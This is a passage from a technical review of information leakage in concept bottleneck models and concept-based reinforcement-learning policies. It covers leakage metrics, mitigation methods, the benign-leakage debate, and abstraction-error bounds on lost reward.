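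In a starker example, Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and answer correctly, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found no difference. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the model with a λ of 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points.

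A fall in accuracy when someone supplies the true concept values is good evidence of leakage, but a model can leak without showing one. The main example is concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Their designers usually expose them to interventions during training, so the models learn to do well when given true values, but the vectors can still carry a lot of other information. On the bird images, removing up to 90% of the concepts from such a model left its accuracy essentially unchanged, which is hard to explain if the model identifies species by their concepts.

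### Estimating the leak in bits

Information estimates are meant to catch leaks that the swap test misses. For each concept i, Parisini and colleagues calculate a concepts-task leakage score:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the predicted concept and c_i the true one. The score is how much more information the predicted concept carries about the answer than the true one does, as a share of the total information in the answer. In the first Pong example, the best action can be determined from the predicted concept but is independent of the true one, so the score is 1, the maximum. A corresponding score measures interconcept leakage. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. The average CTL also correlated with the loss of accuracy in the swap test, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84 across datasets.

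The score measures each concept separately, so it can miss information spread across several. In the example with ten concepts, each carries only about 0.05 bits about the best action, so the average score is 0.05, even though the ten together reveal it completely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of about this size in practice, with an average CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs, from one training run each. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the information bypassed the concept layer and did not leak into it.

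Makonnen and colleagues estimate the leak from all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts combined. If the average log loss is 0.9 bits with the true concepts alone and 0.3 with both, the estimated leak is 0.6 bits. In tests on synthetic data where they controlled the leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended heavily on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable, while random forests often produced negative estimates, even though the true leak can't be negative. A classifier too weak to extract the leaked information will also underestimate the leak.

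Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where a leak occurs. They first fit a tree to the true yes/no concepts, then check whether the soft values can split any of its final groups further. In the first Pong example, one group would contain all the frames with the ball above the paddle, half of them labelled "up" and half "wait". Splitting this group at a probability of 0.94 would separate the two labels completely, for a gain of 1 bit. This is more useful to an auditor than a single score because it shows the concept, the threshold and the situations affected.

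### What makes a model leak more

Parisini and colleagues used their leakage scores to look for causes of leakage. A small λ increased leakage, as expected, but raising λ never eliminated it, and above about 10 the models often failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Raw concept scores leaked more than probabilities. Leaving out concepts that the task required increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, presumably because the model had to get the missing information another way.

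The last cause they found is awkward for anyone who wants a readable action head. When the right answer was not a simple weighted sum of the concepts, models with a linear label predictor leaked more in seven of nine comparisons. Suppose a policy should move only if exactly one of two concepts holds. No weighted sum of two yes/no values can express this rule, but a jointly trained predictor can get around the problem by bending the values:

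| True concepts | Predicted values | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | 0 and 0 | 0 | stay |
| One holds | 1 and 0.4 | 1.4 | move |
| Both hold | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.1 | stay |

The action head only checks whether the sum of the concept values is above 1.25, which a person can easily understand. Each value also rounds to its correct label. But the decision is now made inside the concept predictor, where nobody can read it. Simplifying the action head can therefore make the whole policy harder to audit.

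### Why policies have more room to leak

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers that process one image at a time. A policy makes thousands of connected decisions, and information has several more ways to leak past its concept layer.

The concept predictor in a learned policy often receives several frames at once or has a memory. The latest frame is enough to judge a concept such as "ball above paddle", but the probability the predictor assigns to it can vary with anything the predictor has received so far.

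An action head with memory can combine signals that are too weak to matter individually. Suppose an opponent has one of two playing styles and keeps it for the whole game, and the second decimal of a concept's value predicts the style correctly 55% of the time. Each value then carries about 0.007 bits of information about the style, which an auditor would probably dismiss as noise. But if the errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 decisions, which takes just over a minute at 15 decisions a second, identifies the style 99.9% of the time.

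Even rounded concepts can carry extra information in the timing of their changes. Suppose the ball crosses the level of the paddle once every 50 decisions, and the predictor updates "ball above paddle" one decision late whenever the opponent is moving up. If that happens at half the crossings, the concept is wrong once in 100 decisions, and 99% accuracy would satisfy most auditors. An action head with memory could use the other concepts to determine when the change was due, and so recover the opponent's direction at every crossing.

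These are examples of what a policy could do, and reward may not push it to do any of them. But the way designers build concept policies makes them possible. In their 2026 study of concept selection, Raman and colleagues pass the concept predictor's raw scores to the action head "to preserve information". They argue that k yes/no concepts distinguish at most 2^k situations, but that limit doesn't apply to an action head that receives raw scores. Freezing the concept predictor, as LICORICE does, keeps reward from training it to leak. However, nothing in training encouraged Mahinpei and colleagues' predictor to leak either, and its soft values still revealed whether a digit was odd or even.

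It is unclear whether anyone has estimated leakage in bits for a trained policy. The 2025 and 2026 measurements described here all concern classifiers or synthetic data. The nearest equivalent for policies is Grupen's swap test, in which a slight fall in reward suggested a small leak in one game. But swapping in true values can also tell an agent about things it couldn't see, such as a distant teammate, and that benefit may have hidden part of the loss in reward.

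To adapt the information estimates to policies, the auditor would have to replace the correct answer y with an expert's action or the policy's own. The policy's own action shows what the action head responds to, whether or not the response is useful. The number of frames can also overstate the amount of evidence, since 10,000 frames from 20 games may contain only 20 independent examples of a fact that stays fixed throughout a game, such as the opponent's style. The auditor should fit the classifiers on some games and test them on others. Otherwise, the classifiers can learn to identify individual games, and the estimates can show a leak that isn't there.

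In the swap test, a different action leads to different situations later, which complicates the results. An auditor can avoid this by replaying recorded frames, swapping in the true concepts, and counting how often the chosen action changes. The most informative frames are those where every predicted concept already rounds to its true value, because any change of action there must come from the decimals.

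## Closing the leak or keeping it under control

A designer who finds a leak can try to close it, or leave it open and limit its effects. Closing it usually makes the model less accurate, especially when the concept list omits something the task requires. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

### Rounding and separate training

Makonnen and colleagues trace the standard advice to Margeloiu and colleagues, who recommended rounding the concepts and training the two parts independently. Together, these measures keep the concept predictor from learning to pass on extra information through decimals or wrong yes/no answers.

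But the concept predictor and the action head can't adapt to each other. Suppose the concept predictor in a Pong policy misses "ball approaching" in a third of the frames where it is true. An action head trained on the predictor's outputs would learn that a "no" is sometimes wrong, while one trained on true values would treat every "no" as correct and leave the paddle where it is.

Neither measure helps with leakage through irrelevant concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that this can happen even when the concepts are hard, much as Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts helped to tell odd digits from even ones.

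### Predicting the concepts in sequence

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons why hard models were less accurate than soft ones. The concept list may be incomplete, and the predictor predicts each concept separately, without accounting for how concepts go together. For example, when an animal has either fur or scales but not both, the predictor might give each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two separately would then produce an animal with both or neither half the time.

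The proposed solution predicts the concepts one after another and feeds each answer into the next prediction. After a yes to "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to almost zero. The model draws 200 complete sets of yes/no answers this way, applies the label predictor to each set, and averages the results. A probability of 0.6 becomes a yes in about 120 of the 200 sets. This keeps the uncertainty that rounding discards, while the label predictor still receives only yes/no answers.

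Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with all 112 concepts. The middle column shows how often a model got every concept right for the same bird.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

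With a λ of 0.01, the soft model named most species correctly but got the full list of concepts right for only one bird in a thousand. This test is strict, since a model with 94% accuracy on each concept and independent errors would do no better. Still, the soft model's less accurate concept predictions hardly reduced its species accuracy, which suggests that it relied on something else.

The sequential model nearly matched the best soft model, but its two scores are suspiciously close. Birds of the same species share concept labels, so the model may be identifying the species first and deriving the concepts from it.

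Sequential prediction makes corrections easier. In the toy Pong policy, the auditor had to edit both "above" and "below" to correct one fact. A sequential model would adjust "below" once the auditor set "above", and it can also revise concepts earlier in the sequence.

But this method is slow. Based on the times Havasi and colleagues report, training on the bird data took about 4.6 hours instead of 53 minutes. A policy that makes 15 decisions a second would have to draw 3,000 sets of concepts a second, with the concepts in each set drawn one at a time.

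Linking the concepts could in principle open a new leak. Park tested a different design that also represents how concepts relate to each other and found no sign of a leak. The design's accuracy stayed at or near chance with shuffled labels, and improved when it was given the true concepts.

### Penalising everything except the concept

Since the usual concept loss doesn't discourage a unit from containing more than its concept, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the unit's value towards a fixed target, +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. For a true concept, the penalty on a value z is

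(z − 3)² / 2

and a number γ sets how much it counts. Training also adds random noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the unit for "ball above paddle" takes the value 3.5 when the opponent is moving down and 2.5 when it is moving up. The penalty is 0.125 in both cases. Because of the noise, an action head that splits the values at 3 gets the opponent's direction right only 69% of the time. To raise that to 98%, the predictor would have to use 5 and 1, which would increase the penalty sixteenfold, to 2.

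Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some features of each image off the concept list and estimating the share of uncertainty about those features that the concept layer removed. The table shows this share and the accuracy on the main task.

| Images | Result | No penalty | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 3D shapes | Leakage | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
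| | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Leakage | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| | Accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | Leakage | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | Accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

In the 3D image task, the model had to name the object's shape, which none of the concepts described. A high γ closed the leak, and accuracy fell to about 30%, probably the best possible from the concepts alone. With a low γ, the model still named every shape correctly, so information about shape must have been leaking through the concept layer. Measured leakage was only 2.5%, because the measure covered the colours of the floor and walls but not the shape. An auditor who relied on that measure would have missed the most important leak.

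On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by about three points and removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult when images vary a lot. The penalty still made interventions more dependable, especially at low and medium γ, whereas in ordinary concept bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error.

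### Confining the leak to a few branches

The decision trees of Ragkousis and Parbhoo can control a leak as well as locate it. The method first fits a hard tree to the true yes/no concepts, then checks whether soft values can split any of its final groups further. The finished model keeps these extra tests, so it uses leaked information only in the groups they split. The extra tests can use only the soft values of concepts already on the path to the group, and the minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must depend on the extra information in the decimals.

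In the bird data, one group contained red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the available concepts could not distinguish. The extended tree separates them according to whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" is below 70%. Both species have the same yes/no label for that concept, so the difference in probability must reflect something else in the photographs, which the tree doesn't identify.

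The tree reveals much larger leaks in jointly trained models than in separately trained ones. In a small test with the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, the hard tree had fifteen final groups. Soft values from a separately trained predictor extended three of them, and those from a jointly trained predictor extended six. In one group, accuracy was 45% with hard concepts, 58% with soft values from separate training and 81% with soft values from joint training. The leak was 0.23 bits with separate training and 0.97 bits with joint training.

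Confining the leak also limits how much accuracy it adds. On the bird dataset with 45 concepts, the hard tree was 46.5% accurate and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft values anywhere reached 55.6%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo concede that the merged trees become hard to read on very large datasets.

### A side channel with an off switch

A designer can also carry the missing information in a separate side channel. Havasi and colleagues built one from unnamed yes/no values, 100 of them for the birds, which the user can switch off. A small network then estimates these values from the named concepts, so the prediction depends on the named concepts alone. With a shortened concept list, the model matched a soft joint model when the side channel was on and a hard model without a side channel when it was off.

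The difference between the two settings indicates how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues express this as a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts c carry about the answer y, divided by the information that c and the input x together carry about y. If the concepts supply 3 of the 4 available bits, C is 0.75.

Eight yes/no values are enough to identify one of 200 species, so a side channel with 100 could easily encode the whole answer and make the named concepts irrelevant. Koh and colleagues had worried about this. But interventions on the side-channel models worked about as well as on a model trained with the complete list of concepts, except on birds when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites this work for the claim that side channels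 sacrifice interventions, but the experiments did not find that.

The result is probably due to the label predictor learning from the *true* concepts together with the unnamed values. The true concepts already gave it reliable concept information, so the unnamed values were useful only for information the concepts lacked.

### The case for leaving a leak open

Espinosa Zarlenga turned this idea into a general defence of leakage, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The argument starts from the fact that most concept lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can know in advance every concept a task will require. Lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concepts leave out useful information in the input, an accurate model has to get it some other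 way. And people are unlikely to give up much accuracy for interpretability.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes distinguishing benign leakage from harmful leakage. For each concept i, the model passes on a named part Nᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ. C stands for the true concepts, X for the input, Y for the right answer, and R for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

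- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the input that helps with the answer and that the concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y; Nᵢ | Rᵢ, all other concepts' parts) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | all other true concepts). The named part adds as much about the answer as the true concept would.

The Pong policy had a concept for "ball above paddle" but none for the opponent. Sufficiency therefore requires the remainder to contain the opponent's direction. Localization fails if the remainder also contains a copy of "ball above paddle". The named part would then add no information, and overwriting it might not change the action.

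To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It sets every concept to its true value, leaves the remainders alone, and measures the error in the answer. The lowest value this term can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y left when someone knows only the true concepts. Reducing the loss therefore means increasing I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency.

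The proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localization should occur because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a true value the model already has is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. This explanation is plausible and the experiments support it, but it doesn't guarantee localization.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed values

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unnamed values and was trained with the new loss. The comparison model had no unnamed values, and its two parts were trained independently. It fed soft concepts to its label predictor, but that predictor had learned from true concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga treats the model as having minimal leakage.

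The model with the unnamed values identified the correct species for 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for the comparison model. It predicted the concepts almost as well (93.7 versus 93.9, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). It also gained more from interventions overall.

Both models used a linear label predictor, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare what they relied on by looking at their weights. For each species, he counted how many of the five largest weights the two models had in common. They shared an average of 4.31. Two copies of the comparison model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45, which was not significantly different from 4.31. When the model with 500 unnamed values was trained without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

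The loss changes how a model uses its concepts. With 522 values available, the model put its largest weights on nearly the same few concepts as a comparison model that had only concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the comparison model counts as interpretable, this one should too.

### Does benign leakage help an auditor?

That conclusion does not hold for an audit, because the largest weights may not determine the answer. Suppose every value is 1, and five named concepts each have a weight of 2, while the 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.1. The named concepts add 10 to a species' score and the unnamed values add 50. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, although the unnamed values contribute five times as much. Unnamed values also aren't limited to between 0 and 1, as named values are, so even one with a small weight can have a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga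 does not report the combined contribution of the 500 values.

Their influence must be large. The gap in accuracy means that the larger model was right and the comparison model was wrong on at least a quarter of the test birds. The 22 concepts probably don't explain many of those answers.

A model's response to interventions isn't conclusive either. If correcting a concept improves the answer, the concept matters, but other things may matter more. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no loss for predicting concepts was trained with the new term applied to 22 of its internal units. Overwriting those units with true concept values then improved its answers, although an auditor would be unlikely to call the network transparent.

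Sufficiency may even make auditing harder. If each species usually appears against the same scenery, the scenery contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, and a sufficient remainder has to include it. The definition doesn't distinguish missing concepts from shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside, along with other safety concerns, as a problem for neural networks in general. That is reasonable in a paper about concept models, but looking for shortcuts is one of an auditor's main tasks, and a bottleneck is supposed to make them easier to find.

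Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This is true if the explanation has to show why a bird belongs to its species. But an auditor wants to know why the model gave its answer, and for a leak-free model the concept values and the label predictor explain that, even when the answer is wrong.

### Leakage poisoning

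Interventions can work well on familiar images and badly on unfamiliar ones. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to at most a tenth of each test image and then corrected the concepts. With all its concepts corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Each correction replaces a value with a constant, so nothing from the noisy image is left once every concept has been corrected.

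Concept embedding models, by contrast, remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected. Correcting the concepts does not remove the extra information in their vectors. This information makes up for concepts missing from the list when an image is familiar, but it may be meaningless when the image is unfamiliar, and the label predictor still uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

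Their own design, MixCEM, lets less extra information through when its prediction of a concept is uncertain. It multiplies the extra part by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H is entropy in bits. The extra part keeps 81% of its strength when p is 0.97 and 3% when p is 0.6. Training also includes a loss on the model's answers when it is given the true concepts and the extra part is removed. The 2026 loss leaves the remainders in place, so it doesn't train a model to work without them.

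MixCEM responded much better to corrections on noisy images, but it was still not robust to noise. On a bird dataset with a reduced concept list, its accuracy without corrections fell from 74.5% on clean images to 29.7% when noise affected 5% of the pixels. A standard concept embedding model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 24.1%. Corrections also require an expert who can still recognize the concept in the image.

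Relying on uncertainty is a weakness for policies in particular. When Pong's opponent stops following the ball, every frame still looks normal, so the concept predictor would probably remain confident and the misleading information would pass at nearly full strength. But MixCEM did better than similar models when birds appeared against new backgrounds, so its training may offer some protection even when uncertainty doesn't rise.

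Policies often end up in unfamiliar situations, partly because of their own actions. On real robots, Zabounidis and colleagues' side-channel policy won none of its games with corrected concepts. Poisoning may have contributed, but the policy also lacked two of the concepts it needed.

### A full account or a partial one

Researchers who want to close the leak would accept a less accurate model so that an auditor can explain it fully. With 22 bird concepts, such a model is wrong more than half the time, but the auditor can trace each mistake to a wrong concept value, a bad weight or a concept missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a more accurate model, even if the auditor can explain only part of it, and sees no good argument for choosing the less accurate one.

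A partial account may be enough for someone who mainly wants to correct the model's misperceptions, provided the inputs are familiar. It is not enough for finding bad reasons behind good behaviour, because it may leave those reasons out.

As a practical compromise, an auditor can use Havasi and colleagues' switch to replay recorded situations with the side channel on and off, and note where the policy's action changes. In those situations the named concepts don't account for what the policy does, and the auditor has to look for a missing concept or a shortcut. If the action changes in most of the recorded situations, the concept list is too short for the audit.

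## What the restriction costs in performance

A concept policy can't distinguish situations that have the same concept values, so it can earn less reward if the concept list leaves out something the task requires. A Pong policy that receives the ball's position but not its speed responds identically to a slow ball and a fast one. This is harmless when "up" is the right move for both, but the policy loses points when only the fast ball requires an early start.

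### A limit on the loss

Research on state abstraction, which merges situations to make a task smaller, gives an upper limit on this loss. As in VIPER, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, here assuming perfect play from then on. The abstraction error ε is the largest gap in this value between situations that the concepts merge:

ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

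The maximum is over all actions a and all pairs s and s′ with the same concept values. The limit also depends on the discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved that the best policy for the merged version of a task loses at most

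2ε / (1 − γ)²

Merging can distort the value of an action by up to ε/(1 − γ). If the best action looks worse by that amount and another looks better by the same amount, the agent may pick an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ). It may repeat the mistake at every step, and with discounting an endless task counts as 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the agent can collect a total discounted reward of at most 10, and an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9)² = 2. With γ = 0.99, the maximum total is 100. An ε of 0.5 is half of one step's maximum reward, but it gives a limit of 2 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99)² = 10,000, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100.

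The limit is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9, or 0.5% of the total possible reward, and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, or 0.005% of the total. So when the agent looks ten times as far ahead, the concepts have to be a hundred times as precise relative to the total possible reward. Even the longer horizon, about 100 steps, covers less than seven seconds of play at 15 decisions a second.

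### Is the limit too pessimistic?

*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) studied a very similar upper limit on the loss and constructed tasks in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to it, so the squared term is not just a weakness of the proof.

In these tasks, the agent can stay in state A and incur a small penalty at every step, or move to state B and stay there with no penalty. The abstraction merges B with many high-penalty states and A with many low-penalty ones. If training gives every state equal weight, the agent overestimates the penalty in B and stays in A. If training weights states by how often the policy visits them, B's own value mostly determines the estimate for its group, and the agent moves to B. The merged description allows the right choice in both cases, so the loss comes from the weighting used in training.

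With this second weighting, Van Roy's limit on the average loss has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). That is encouraging for concept policies, which usually learn from their own play. But Van Roy cautioned that no known algorithm was guaranteed to find such a solution in general.

Performance can also drop suddenly. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments that merged more and more situations in several small tasks. In a taxi task, the agent performed well until ε reached about 0.02, then its performance fell sharply. The task rewards only reaching the goal, so an agent that has lost one essential fact earns no reward. Merging did much less damage in a randomly generated task with many nearly optimal policies. A designer who removes concepts one at a time and sees no harm may therefore find that removing one more makes the policy fail.

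### Choosing concepts that separate decisions

Raman and colleagues used the limit to choose concepts automatically. Their introductory example has four states in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The designer may give it one of two concepts, "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three".

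The first concept is enough for perfect play, because the agent can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones. The second is true only of state 3, so the agent has to do the same thing in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. The published averages, 9.5 and 9.1, match γ = 0.9 with each starting state equally likely:

| Starting state | Total with "even" | Total with "divisible by three" |
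|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The example also shows that the limit can be far above the actual loss. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an ε of 1.9. With that ε, the formula gives a limit of 380, but the largest actual loss is 0.9.

The selection algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from a bank of candidate concepts and an existing policy that doesn't use them. It estimates action values for that policy and computes, for every pair of situations, the largest gap over all actions, D(s, s′). It then picks at most k concepts to minimise

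Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept differs between the two situations and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only the gaps between situations that the chosen concepts fail to separate. In the four-state example, "even" leaves a sum of 0. "Divisible by three" leaves 3.8, because it merges state 1 with states 2 and 4, and each of these two pairs adds 1.9. The concepts must also separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the existing policy acts differently. Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75.

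They prove that a stricter version finds the smallest possible ε for k concepts. That version sets ρ to 0 and counts a pair as separated only if every pair with a larger gap is separated too. In their experiments they dropped this ordering rule as too pessimistic, so the proof doesn't cover the version that produced their results. CartPole scores fell when they restored the rule.

Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice the algorithm took less than ten minutes on each task, because agents encounter few of the possible combinations. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the agent encountered 1,951 combinations out of a possible 2^228. The algorithm also works with a mediocre starting policy. In MiniGrid, a grid puzzle with a key and a door, 100,000 steps of training were enough.

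### What better concepts gained

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on MiniGrid, Pong, Boxing, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chooses insulin doses. They kept a quarter of the candidate concepts and compared DRS with three simpler methods, which chose concepts at random, by how much their values varied, or by how well each concept alone explained the action values. The table shows DRS's lead over the best of the three.

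| Task | With true concept values | With predicted values, half of them corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | no lead | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | 44% | not tested |

These percentages measure how much the choice of concepts affects performance. The effect is large in some tasks and very small in Boxing. Every policy in the comparison had a bottleneck, so the percentages don't show how much performance a policy loses by using concepts. They can also make a weak result look strong, since a rise from 10 to 26 points out of 100 is a gain of 160%.

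In MiniGrid, DRS consistently chose concepts about the direction the agent was facing, and the two non-random alternatives left them out. But on the bird photographs, choosing the attributes that varied most gave the same 112 that researchers had selected by hand from 312. With 80 attributes, accuracy stayed within 0.6% of the accuracy with the hand-selected set.

For the last column, a program corrected a random half of the concepts by replacing them with their true values. Raman and colleagues argue that well-chosen concepts make these corrections more effective. In CartPole, however, correcting half the concepts raised DRS's own reward by only 7%, so most of its 40% lead probably existed before any correction. Correcting three quarters of them raised the reward by 30%.

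The theorem on corrections adds little because its conclusion nearly restates its assumptions. The assumptions are that a smaller ε means more reward when all concepts are correct, and that the ranking of two concept sets stays the same as accuracy changes. The conclusion is that the set with the smaller ε also yields at least as much reward after corrections.

### More concepts or more accurate ones

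A policy can fail because it has too few concepts or because its concept values are wrong. In CartPole, a policy scores 100 if it balances the pole for all 500 steps. Policies with two concepts scored at most 38, however accurate their concept predictors were. With 85% accurate predictors, the maximum was 43 regardless of the number of concepts. A policy with three concepts and 95% accurate predictors scored 77.

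Errors accumulate across concepts. If errors are independent and each concept is predicted with 95% accuracy, at least one of three concepts is wrong in 14% of steps. At 85% accuracy, this rises to 39%. An accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid, but not for good performance in Pong or insulin dosing.

Extra concepts can partly protect against prediction errors. Suppose one concept truly differs between two situations and the predictor is 85% accurate. The predictions will still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. With two such concepts, the chance that at least one still differs is 93.5%. A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, uses this calculation to choose concepts for unreliable predictors. It can do worse after corrections because it chose its concepts to suit the original error rates.

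The calculation assumes random errors. Raman and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a small ε if an adversary chooses where the errors occur. The adversary takes the two situations with the largest gap in action values and changes the concepts in one to match those in the other. This makes ε as large as it can be, even though each predictor is wrong in only one situation.

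In the four-state example, if state 2 is mislabeled as odd, a policy that stays on odd numbers will remain there forever and earn nothing from then on. The proof concerns ε rather than average reward, which could fall only slightly if the agent rarely visits the affected situation. But an auditor who knows only that a predictor is 99% accurate can't tell whether its errors occur in the situations that matter most.

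### Three sources of lost reward

A concept policy can lose reward because concepts are missing, because their predicted values are wrong, or because a simple action head makes poor use of them. A single score combines these losses, but Grandien and colleagues reported enough combinations in Pong and Boxing to separate them. In the table, "pruned" means an expert removed some concepts. All the policies come from networks with two hidden layers.

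| Action head and source of objects | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, game memory | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Neural, learned detector | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Rules, game memory | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Rules, learned detector | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Boxing with all concepts, using the learned detector lowered the score by 28 points, while switching to rules lowered it by less than 2. In Pong, the rules caused the larger loss, 12.6 points, compared with 0.6 from the detector. Using both in Pong lowered the score by 25 points, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. Each score is an average over only five games, so the small differences may be noise.

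Removing concepts made every Boxing policy perform worse but the rule-based Pong policies perform better, probably because a shorter list of concepts is easier to turn into rules. The rules were still not very readable. Grandien and colleagues describe many rules with long conditions, and several rules that recommend different actions can apply at once.

Kohler and colleagues isolated the effect of a simpler action head on performance by giving every policy the same correct inputs. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only sufficiently simple policies reached the target score, and a tree gave the best balance of reward and readability. But none of the simplified policies reached the target in Seaquest, which has 180 input values compared with Pong's 20. The candidates included small neural networks, so the failure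 reflects the policies' limited size as well as the choice of trees or rules.

Missing concepts are the hardest of these problems to repair after training. A better detector can correct wrong concept values, and a larger action head can make fuller use of those values, but neither can supply a fact that isn't on the concept list. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which concerns classifiers, narrows the accuracy gap by training the label predictor with guidance from an ordinary network. This can help the predictor use the concepts better, but it can't recover missing information unless that information leaks through the concept values.

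### Labels and expert time

Concept bottlenecks can require human labelling, which performance scores don't measure. Ye and colleagues cut the number of labelled frames for Pong to 5,000, but each frame needs values for seven concepts, or 35,000 values in total. At five seconds per value, labelling them would take about 49 hours, and adding a forgotten concept would take another seven. People also can't read the paddle's acceleration from a single frame, so in practice the labels came from the game's software.

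When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, 30% of them were wrong in the key-and-door task, and the policy earned 83% of the reference reward. In the task of avoiding moving obstacles, the labelling error was 13% and the policy earned 88%. In CartPole, Pong and Boxing, policies trained on GPT-4o's labels earned less than a quarter of the reference reward. More labels did not reliably help, presumably because they brought more errors.

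Computing time is a smaller concern. Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBot in 7.5 hours on average and a pixel agent in 10.8, but the SCoBot's shorter time depended on reading objects from the game's memory. They do not report how long the experts spent choosing relations, pruning concepts and writing rewards. DRS would automate only part of this work.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

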